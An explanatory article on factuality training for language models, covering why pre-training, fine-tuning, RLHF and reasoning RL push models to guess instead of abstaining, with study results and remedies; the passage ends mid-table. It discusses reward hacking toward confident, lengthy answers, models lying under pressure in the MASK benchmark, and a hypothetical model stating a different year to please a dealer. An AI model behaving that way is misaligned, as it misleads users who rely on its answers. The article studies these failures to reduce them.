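# Factuality training for large language models, and how it differs from fine-tuning for helpfulness

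## What factuality training is and how it departs from ordinary training

Factuality training is the part of a large language model's training that aims to make it state true, checkable things and admit when it does not know. It is needed because the ordinary stages of training produce a model that writes fluently whether or not it has the facts. Such a model hallucinates, meaning it presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Developers apply factuality training to the same models that they train to be helpful, meaning good at doing what the user asked, and they mostly use the same algorithms. How well the published methods work is disputed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of them and found almost no significant improvement over the starting model on a common benchmark.

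In an invented example, someone asks a model for the birth year of Odile Varnesse, an obscure Belgian lichenologist born in 1871. The model might answer correctly, say "I don't know" (which the literature calls abstention), or confidently give the wrong year, 1874, along with a birthplace. Someone who needs the date for a museum label would prefer the correct answer, then the abstention, then the wrong answer, which would end up on the label. None of the ordinary stages of training reliably ranks the answers in that order.

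### What the ordinary stages do with the three answers

The first and largest stage is pre-training. The model works through a huge corpus of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

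where θ stands for the weights, D for the corpus, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. Training pushes up the probability that the model gives to whatever token really came next. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the corpus carries no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. If one page in the corpus gives Varnesse's birth year, training raises the probability of that year, misprint or not. If no page does, the model still has to put its probability somewhere, and plausible years will get nearly all of it. "I don't know" hardly ever turns up at that point in a biographical entry, so it gets next to nothing.

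A base model, which has only been through pre-training, continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the later stages changed what the model did with it.

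The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example answers, so that the model learns to imitate them. In the Varnesse example, if an annotator looked the year up and wrote 1871, training raises the probability of 1871 and lowers that of every other answer, including "I don't know", even if the model had no way of knowing the year. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on short factual questions, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and averaging over four benchmarks, with no documents for the model to consult. Before the extra training, the model abstained on about 15% of questions and got 32% right. After SFT on the correct answers, it abstained on none, and got 25% right and 75% wrong. This was SFT on bare question-and-answer pairs rather than a broad mix of instructions, so the effect may not be as large in an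 ordinary chatbot.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example answer with a score. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, the subtle preferences that are hard to write down. The reward model does not look up Varnesse, so a warm, detailed paragraph will score about the same whether it says 1874 or 1871, and a bare "I don't know" has to compete with both versions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) warns that RLHF can treat abstention as unhelpful. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard reward often favours longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims. Developers know about this preference for length, and the recipe in *Rufus-Air*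 (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the answer.

The effect of RLHF on abstention is less uniform than those warnings suggest. Wei and colleagues found that the RLHF baseline left abstention at about 16% for Qwen 2.5 7B and raised it from about 15% to about 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers on both models, steeply on Llama and by about a percentage point on Qwen. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that measures something other than truth.

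Reasoning RL also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards a correct final answer on tasks that a program can check. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, a program compares mathematical answers with the known solution, code earns its reward only if it passes every test case, and answers to other tasks must exactly match the stored answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this kind of reward because every prompt in its data had an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a separate reward model and the noise it would add.

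An exact-match reward gives the correct answer, 1871, full marks and gives both 1874 and "I don't know" zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Several groups have found that this kind of reward severely reduces abstention. When Wei and colleagues trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward, abstention fell to zero on Llama and below 1% on Qwen. Llama's accuracy rose from 32% to 37%, but its wrong answers rose from 53% to 63%. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Instructions at the time of use do not easily fix this. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 frontier models with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain, and abstention stayed near zero as the penalty went from 1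 to 100.

### The algorithms

Two families of algorithm turn a judgement about answers into a change in the model, and both recur throughout the literature on factuality.

Preference optimization works offline, from a fixed set of answers already labeled as better or worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model (*Beyond Static Models*, 2026). Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable.

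On-policy reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model writes throughout training, so the reward acts on what the model currently produces. *Rufus-Air* gives this as the reason for preferring it to DPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, limits how far any single update can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit, samples several answers to the same question, and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) omit in *Honesty Is a Race*.

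Suppose a group of four answers to the Varnesse question contains 1874, 1869, 1871 and "I don't know", and the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The average reward is −0.5, so the correct answer is 1.5 above average and the other three are 0.5 below. GRPO therefore penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as each of the two invented years.

### Factuality, truthfulness, honesty, calibration and grounding

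An answer is factual if its statements are true. If the correct year is 1871, an answer of 1871 is factual and an answer of 1874 is not, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Truthfulness is close to it, but authors usually mean a property of the whole system. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, set it beside two neighbouring properties:

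- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and its beliefs are true, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods. Evans and colleagues treat these properties as matters of degree, because anyone who makes many statements will sometimes be wrong. They also point out that a system with no beliefs that never states anything trivially satisfies all three definitions. Any sensible training target therefore has to reward answers as well as the avoidance of falsehoods.

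Defining honesty for a model requires defining what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers consistently when asked again or asked about related matters. The benchmark then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compares the two answers. This separates honesty, which is whether the statement matches the belief, from accuracy, which is whether the belief matches the facts.

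An answer can therefore be honest but false. Suppose the only reference work in the corpus that mentions Varnesse misprinted her birth year as 1874. The model gives that year however one asks, including to the museum. Its answer is honest because it matches what the model believes, but the year is wrong.

In the opposite case, the same model has the same wrong belief. A dealer in old letters asks it to write a sales listing for some of Varnesse's correspondence and mentions that an earlier birth year would fetch a better price. The model writes 1871. The listing is true and would pass a fact-check, but only by luck. The model is dishonest, because it gives a different year in answer to every neutral question.

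Most hallucinations fit neither case. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday and doctoral dissertation title of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. The chatbot gave three different answers to each question, all wrong. A model that gives 1874, then 1869, then 1881 for Varnesse has no stable belief to be honest or dishonest about, and Ren and colleagues count such cases separately from lies. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the working assumption that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be this kind of invention than a false belief the model has learned. But a model that confidently answers 1874 without any basis still fails the other part of honesty, which is not claiming to know more than one does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no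 insight into what a model assesses as true.

More factual models do not always score higher on honesty, though this evidence depends on the quality of the tests. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government work, found a weak tendency for factuality and honesty scores to rise together. However, GPT-5 had the best factuality score (0.76) and the worst honesty score (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it misreports a belief. More knowledge helps with capability failures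 but may not reduce dishonesty.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is about 60% sure of an answer, that answer alone can't show whether the figure is accurate. One has to collect all the answers given with 60% confidence and check whether roughly six in ten are correct. Evans and colleagues include calibration in what they call broad truthfulness, along with openness about the limits of one's knowledge. A model can be well calibrated even if it knows very little. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it should be.

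Grounding ties each statement to a source, which the user may supply or the model may find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a given context. For example, a user might give the model a newspaper obituary of Varnesse that lists her birth year as 1874 and ask what it says about her birth. The grounded answer is 1874, though that year is wrong. If the model ignores the obituary and answers 1871 from its parametric knowledge (what it can recall from its own weights), the answer is factual but ungrounded. A good answer would attribute the 1874 date to the obituary and mention the conflict.

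### What factuality training changes

Factuality training uses the same algorithms as ordinary training but changes the data, the reward and the treatment of abstention.

The reward shows the difference most clearly. Wei and colleagues keep GRPO's update rule but replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the same four answers about Varnesse, the rewards are now −1 for 1874, −1 for 1869, +1 for 1871 and 0 for "I don't know", with an average of −0.25. The correct answer is 1.25 above the average, the abstention is 0.25 above it and the invented years are 0.75 below it, which matches the museum's ranking.

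Lin and colleagues also changed the data. Their method, FLAME, first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that do not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual instructions, the SFT examples come from the model's own samples instead of human writers, so that training does not teach the model to assert things outside its knowledge. For the next stage, they add a second set of preference pairs, each made up of the most and least accurate of several answers to the same question. An automatic verifier selects these by breaking each answer into claims and checking them against retrieved evidence. DPO then runs as usual on both the helpfulness and factuality pairs.

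The change can also be small. Shi and colleagues altered their models' reinforcement fine-tuning only by making 10% of the problems unanswerable. This restored much of the models' lost tendency to decline to answer, and reduced accuracy only slightly on problems that do have answers.

Amatya and colleagues also concluded that the design of the reward mattered more than the choice between offline and on-policy training, after rebuilding and comparing five methods (DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and a variant of GRPO). But hardly any of the five clearly beat the starting model, so this support is weaker than it looks. The choice of algorithm might well matter more once a reward works.

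| | Pre-training | Instruction tuning (SFT) | RLHF | Factuality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next token | Imitate example answers | Produce answers that people would prefer | State what is true, and abstain where the knowledge is missing |
| Data | A huge text corpus | Instructions with good answers, often from human writers | Prompts, plus human comparisons of answers | Fact-seeking questions, often with the model's own answers to them |
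| Source of the signal | The text itself | The example answer | A reward model that predicts preferences | A reference answer, or a verifier with access to evidence |
| Treatment of "I don't know" | Improbable unless the corpus has it at that point | Less probable unless the examples include it | Varies with the raters; may count as unhelpful | Better than a wrong answer, in methods that score it at all |
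| What counts as success | Good prediction of unseen text | Answers in the right form that follow the instruction | People choose the model's answers over others | Fewer false statements without the loss of true ones |

Reasoning RL does not fit neatly into this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. In that sense it already trains for correctness, and a run on trivia questions with an exact-match reward would improve factual accuracy. But the run would also teach the model to guess at every birth year it has never seen. Whether this counts as factuality training depends on whether abstention is part of the goal, and authors disagree about that.

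### How usage varies

Some authors use "factuality" to mean only factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Others also include abstention, honesty, or both. Of the five methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO score the claims in long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH score short answers and give credit for abstaining. For evaluation, three of the original papers use a measure that resembles precision, one credits refusals, and one leaves refusals out of the denominator.

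The meanings of "truthfulness" and "honesty" also vary. Wei and colleagues define a truthfulness score as the accuracy rate minus the hallucination rate, with an optional weight on abstention that they set to zero by default. *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025) includes factuality and calibration in honesty, expecting an honest model to give accurate information with well-calibrated confidence. Bottman and Oblomkov, by contrast, measure honesty in one experiment as the share of school mathematics problems that a model answers. The experiment rewards the model a fixed amount for "I don't know" without checking whether it could have solved the problem, so the bluff is to abstain on a problem it could solve. The same "I don't know" about Varnesse would earn a positive reward under KnowRL and a neutral one under Wei and colleagues' scheme, but would lower the model's honesty score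 under Bottman and Oblomkov's measure.

The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy. On Wei and colleagues' default score, the older model would get −51 and the newer one −4. The newer model also leads, 46% to 24%, on the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

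A model can raise the last of these measures by declining hard questions, without learning any new facts. Amatya and colleagues found something like this in the released KnowRL model. It abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose mechanically because the metric excludes refusals.

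## Why ordinary training produces false statements

Pre-training would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every page in its corpus were true. OpenAI circulated a mathematical argument for this as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Later stages of training correct some of these falsehoods but produce others.

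### Pre-training on a flawless corpus

Kalai and colleagues turn text generation into a classification problem. They split a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, where E contains every text with at least one falsehood. They assume that the corpus contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which a classifier must decide whether each text is valid. Half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the corpus, and the other half are picked at random from E.

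Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and err for the share of its own output that is false. The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

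The second term on the right is the ratio of valid texts to false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the corpus distribution gives to those same texts.

The proof bounds the model's two kinds of mistake on the test separately. A false text above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the test error but more than 1/|E| to the probability that the model writes a falsehood. The other kind of mistake is a true text below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the corpus does. Each text there has probability at most 1/|E|, so the true ones together have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability must be on false texts.

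Suppose a corpus contains only the birthdays of 100 people, each mentioned equally often. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, which makes 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives every date equal probability for each of the other 20 people. Their true dates each get slightly less than 1/36,400, so the model misclassifies them. These dates make up 20% of the corpus and therefore 10% of the test. The model and the corpus both give 80% to the learned dates, so δ is zero. The bound is twice the 10% misclassification rate minus the ratio of valid texts to errors, or 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model writes a wrong birthday 19.9% of the time, since a random guess is right once in 365.

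The model could avoid all of these errors by moving that 20% of its probability to "I don't know". The theorem would still hold, but δ would jump to 20% and the bound would fall below zero. The bound is therefore informative only if δ stays small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token training keeps it small. If one multiplies the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor and rescales the total to 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor is exactly δ in size. A model with a sizeable δ could therefore lower its loss by a simple adjustment, and training will tend to make it. In the birthday corpus, a model that says "I don't know" incurs extra training loss every time the next page gives a date.

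The preprint reprints a chart for GPT-4 that fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model's probabilities matched how often each option was right, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning. The chart measures the calibration of the model's probabilities over texts, which is different from whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The model that says "I don't know" about 20 people has a large δ, but its stated confidence could be perfectly accurate.

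### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can also put a number on the error rate. They use the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an actual answer. It goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. If someone reads 1,000 obituaries and 200 of them concern a person who appears in no other, then about 20% of further obituaries will concern people the reader has not yet come across. A calibrated model has to supply dates for such people as often as the corpus does, and it can only guess them. The bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

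$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues summarize this as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The rule is accurate only for a large corpus. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the floor is close to the lowest achievable error rate. The model's errors are not necessarily on the facts seen once, because the number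 of those facts is only used to estimate how much the corpus leaves out.

The result depends on the assumptions that the corpus has no errors, that questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the answers are random and independent of one another. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to be worse than the first three assumptions, which would raise error rates. The fourth limits the result to arbitrary facts. They cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that, they write, largely corroborates the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

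The singleton rate explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear over and over in the training data. It does not explain invented references. A published paper usually appears on several web pages, so the singleton rate for papers should be low, yet made-up citations have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the data, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their preprint gives a clearer example of a poor model. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes text in tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Models also copy errors in the corpus.

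Even so, a finished system need not hallucinate. OpenAI notes that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would predict text badly, so its calibration error δ would be large. Later training can move a model away from calibration in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues think it should. The theory therefore explains how pre-training produces falsehoods, but not why they remain after later training.

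### How RLHF adds claims

RLHF removes some false statements. OpenAI credits post-training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and cites InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022), an early application of RLHF to a large model. Human raters would probably catch these errors, since the correct answers appear often in the training data and many raters already know them. Few raters know obscure facts, such as the birth date of a little-known lichenologist.

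Raters and reward models respond to how detailed and confident an answer is. Suppose someone asks for a short biography of Varnesse. The model can offer five claims about her that are each 95% likely to be true, and ten further details that are each 60% likely to be true. An answer with only the first five contains 0.25 false claims on average. Including all fifteen raises that to 4.25 and lowers factual precision from 95% to about 72%. A rater who can't check the details sees only that the longer answer is more complete. Confident wording has a similar effect, since "born on 14 March 1871" reads better than "born some time in the 1870s".

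Raters have some reason to prefer the long answer, since it also contains more than twice as many true claims, but they can't tell which claims are true. *FLAME* found that the standard reward likewise favours longer and more detailed answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the result as a form of reward hacking, in which models learn to maximize apparent confidence and fluency because these are correlated with reward. Replacing the human raters with a language model does not obviously help, because the same paper notes that such judges also favour longer answers, even when these contain errors, and often miss subtle inaccuracies.

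The size of the effect varies, as it did between the two models that Wei and colleagues trained. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that RLHF and instruction tuning shift the balance between overconfidence and underconfidence in ways that depend on the data and the objective. Rewarding caution can produce a different mix of hedged answers and confident errors than rewarding confident brevity, even on equally difficult questions. RLHF improves factuality where raters can tell true statements from false ones, but where they can't, it leaves factuality to chance or makes it worse. SFT has a related problem when its example answers contain facts that are new to the model.

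### Reasoning RL and false steps

Reasoning models, which are trained with a reward for correct answers, can hallucinate more than ordinary chat models. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six chat models with six reasoning models from the same families and found that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three of their benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 53% truthfully and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45%. On HaluEval, where the model must pick the factually correct one of two answers, V3 scored 71% and R1 52%. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found that most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning.

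The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems, because only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had been through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled, meaning they learned by SFT to imitate reasoning text written by R1. The distilled models had some of the worst scores. The 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model scored 7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 37% for its ordinary counterpart, and 12% on HaluEval. Random guessing between two answers would score 50% on HaluEval, so ignorance alone can't explain the 12%. Perhaps many of the model's answers were in a form that the scoring did not accept.

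*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares training routes and reports a different pattern. Models that had an initial round of SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards generally hallucinated less. Distillation alone and reinforcement learning without the initial SFT both introduced more subtle hallucinations. That fits the poor results of Li and Ng's distilled models, but not their result for R1, which did have an initial round of SFT. The disagreement is unresolved and may be due to the choice of benchmarks.

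Li and Ng offer three explanations for why a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else could cause hallucination:

- **Noisy updates.** If the model is right with a small probability p, most of its attempts produce no learning signal and a few produce a large one. Li and Ng derive a variance proportional to p(1 − p). That actually shrinks as p falls, and what grows is the noise relative to the average signal. At p = 1%, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean.
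- **Forced exploration.** To find the rare answer that earns a reward, the model has to keep spreading its probability over many answers. Most of these are false, so it will write more false things along the way.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and nothing pushes the model off that answer.

These are reasonable accounts of why learning can be unstable or get stuck, but they apply to any task where correct answers are rare, not just factual questions. They also don't obviously predict that a model will end up worse than it started. The simpler explanation, that such a reward doesn't penalize guessing, is probably at least as important.

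### Rewarding each step

Li and Ng's remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences and has a verifier compare each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, which is the usual score for filler such as "Wait". The reward for the whole output is

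$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where z_j is the j-th of N sentences and R_answer is 1 or 0.

FSPO then adjusts the GRPO update token by token. Suppose the question is which university Varnesse attended, and the model names the correct one but states along the way that she was born in 1874, which the passages contradict. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce every token of this output if its reward was above the group's average. FSPO reverses the sign of the update for the tokens of the 1874 sentence, so training makes that sentence less likely while reinforcing the rest. FSPO also reinforces well-supported sentences in outputs that scored below average, which helps the model escape the dead end described above.

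Li and Ng used FSPO to train models on 2,000 questions that need several facts to answer and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval, and from 65% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 26% to 41% on TruthfulQA. These gains are measured against models without the additional training, so any reinforcement learning on this data might have produced some of them. Plain GRPO on the same mixture is a fairer comparison, and FSPO stayed clearly ahead of it on HaluEval and mathematics throughout training. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 did not help, and gave mediocre results on HaluEval. Amatya and colleagues did not include FSPO among the five methods they rebuilt, so the poor results of those methods don't settle whether FSPO works.

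Two papers from 2026 keep the idea of rewarding steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* attributes the extra hallucinations of reasoning models largely to the reasoning text, where false claims can be more common than in the final answers. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* covers cases in which a model gets a fact wrong in the middle of its reasoning although it has the fact in its weights. Here the developer needs no outside evidence, because the model's other samples will tend to contradict the false step. The paper's method, SSC-GRPO, uses this self-consistency to score each step, which can only work for facts the model has. If every sample guesses at Varnesse's birth year, their disagreement shows that the model is unsure but not which year is right.

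### The loss of refusals

Reasoning RL also weakens a model's tendency to decline questions that have no answer. Shi and colleagues measured this in their *Hallucination Tax* study. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition, making one vague or removing the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites by hand and found that about 87% were unanswerable. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

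Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, with no unanswerable problems, made the models ignore that instruction. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined none after training. Qwen already failed to decline 70% of the problems before training, so reinforcement learning made an existing weakness worse.

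Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. The table shows the results for the two instruction-tuned models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined: unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
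| Declined: unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Correct: MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| Correct: AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy mostly fell by zero to five points, but it fell by seven to ten points for the three Qwen models on the AMC problems, which come from a mathematics competition. The loss grew with the share of training problems that were unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, the average accuracy of the base Qwen2.5-7B on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline any problems when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

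The gain on factual questions doesn't quite support Shi and colleagues' interpretation that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because the test questions are ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Varnesse's birth year has an answer, but the model lacks it. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, "I don't know" gets no reward on any question that has an answer, so the pressure to guess her birth year is the same as before.

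### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its tests rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. However unsure the model is, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Better search and larger models do not remove this incentive, because some questions will always be unanswerable.

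Reasoning RL uses this marking scheme directly as its reward. The scheme affects the other stages indirectly, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

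To show how this affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix on four leading models in February 2026, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, is then prompted to judge whether the two answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The shares of wrong answers in the table were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

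| | Correct, single answer | Correct, with the fix | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The fix removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, but all four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that reports accuracy.

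Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes how the test will mark wrong answers and abstentions, and so how sure the model should be before it answers. If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess. They ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with and without a stated rubric. Without one, GPT-5-mini again abstained on most questions and got 16% right, compared with o4-mini's 21%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 77% wrong, while o4-mini stayed at about 20% right. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses was right, so its abstentions had mostly been sensible.

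The fix also improved all four models' scores under open rubrics, including the version with no penalty. The gain in that version does not come from admitting ignorance, because its instructions forbid abstaining and Kalai and colleagues instead used a procedure that picks the better of the two answers.

Stating the scoring rules does not by itself make a model follow them well. In almost every case, models abstained more as the stated stakes rose. But when an error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, worse than if they had never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that models responded even less to stated penalties. Models probably need training on such rules as well as tests that state them.

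The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not show how much of the remaining hallucination is due to benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and this happened while leaderboards still marked answers right or wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower SimpleQA accuracy, so at least one developer has accepted a slightly lower score in exchange for fewer errors. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also leave out hedged answers such as "probably the early 1870s", which are often the most useful. And people seldom say how much a mistake would matter. Someone writing a museum label will just ask for the year, and the model has to infer that a wrong year would be worse than no answer.

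## Building fine-tuning data from what the model already knows

Example answers can also teach a model to guess. Unlike the model, the people who write answers for SFT can look things up. Suppose an annotator gets a question about Varnesse and writes an accurate answer after looking up her birth year, her university and the herbarium that holds her specimens. If the model has none of these facts in its weights, it may eventually memorize them, but it will also learn to give a year, a university and a herbarium when asked about any obscure botanist, and it will make them up if it doesn't know them.

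The obvious remedy is to keep the example answers within what the model already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned SFT in *Stick to What You Know*. The main difficulty is finding out what the model knows.

### How unfamiliar facts do damage

Researchers had suspected for some years that new facts in fine-tuning data encourage hallucination. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this under controlled conditions with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, now superseded. The questions were short and built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

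They first sorted the questions by how well the base model could answer them. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions. From each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers at temperature 0.5, where it picks with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to place each question in one of four categories.

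| Category | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
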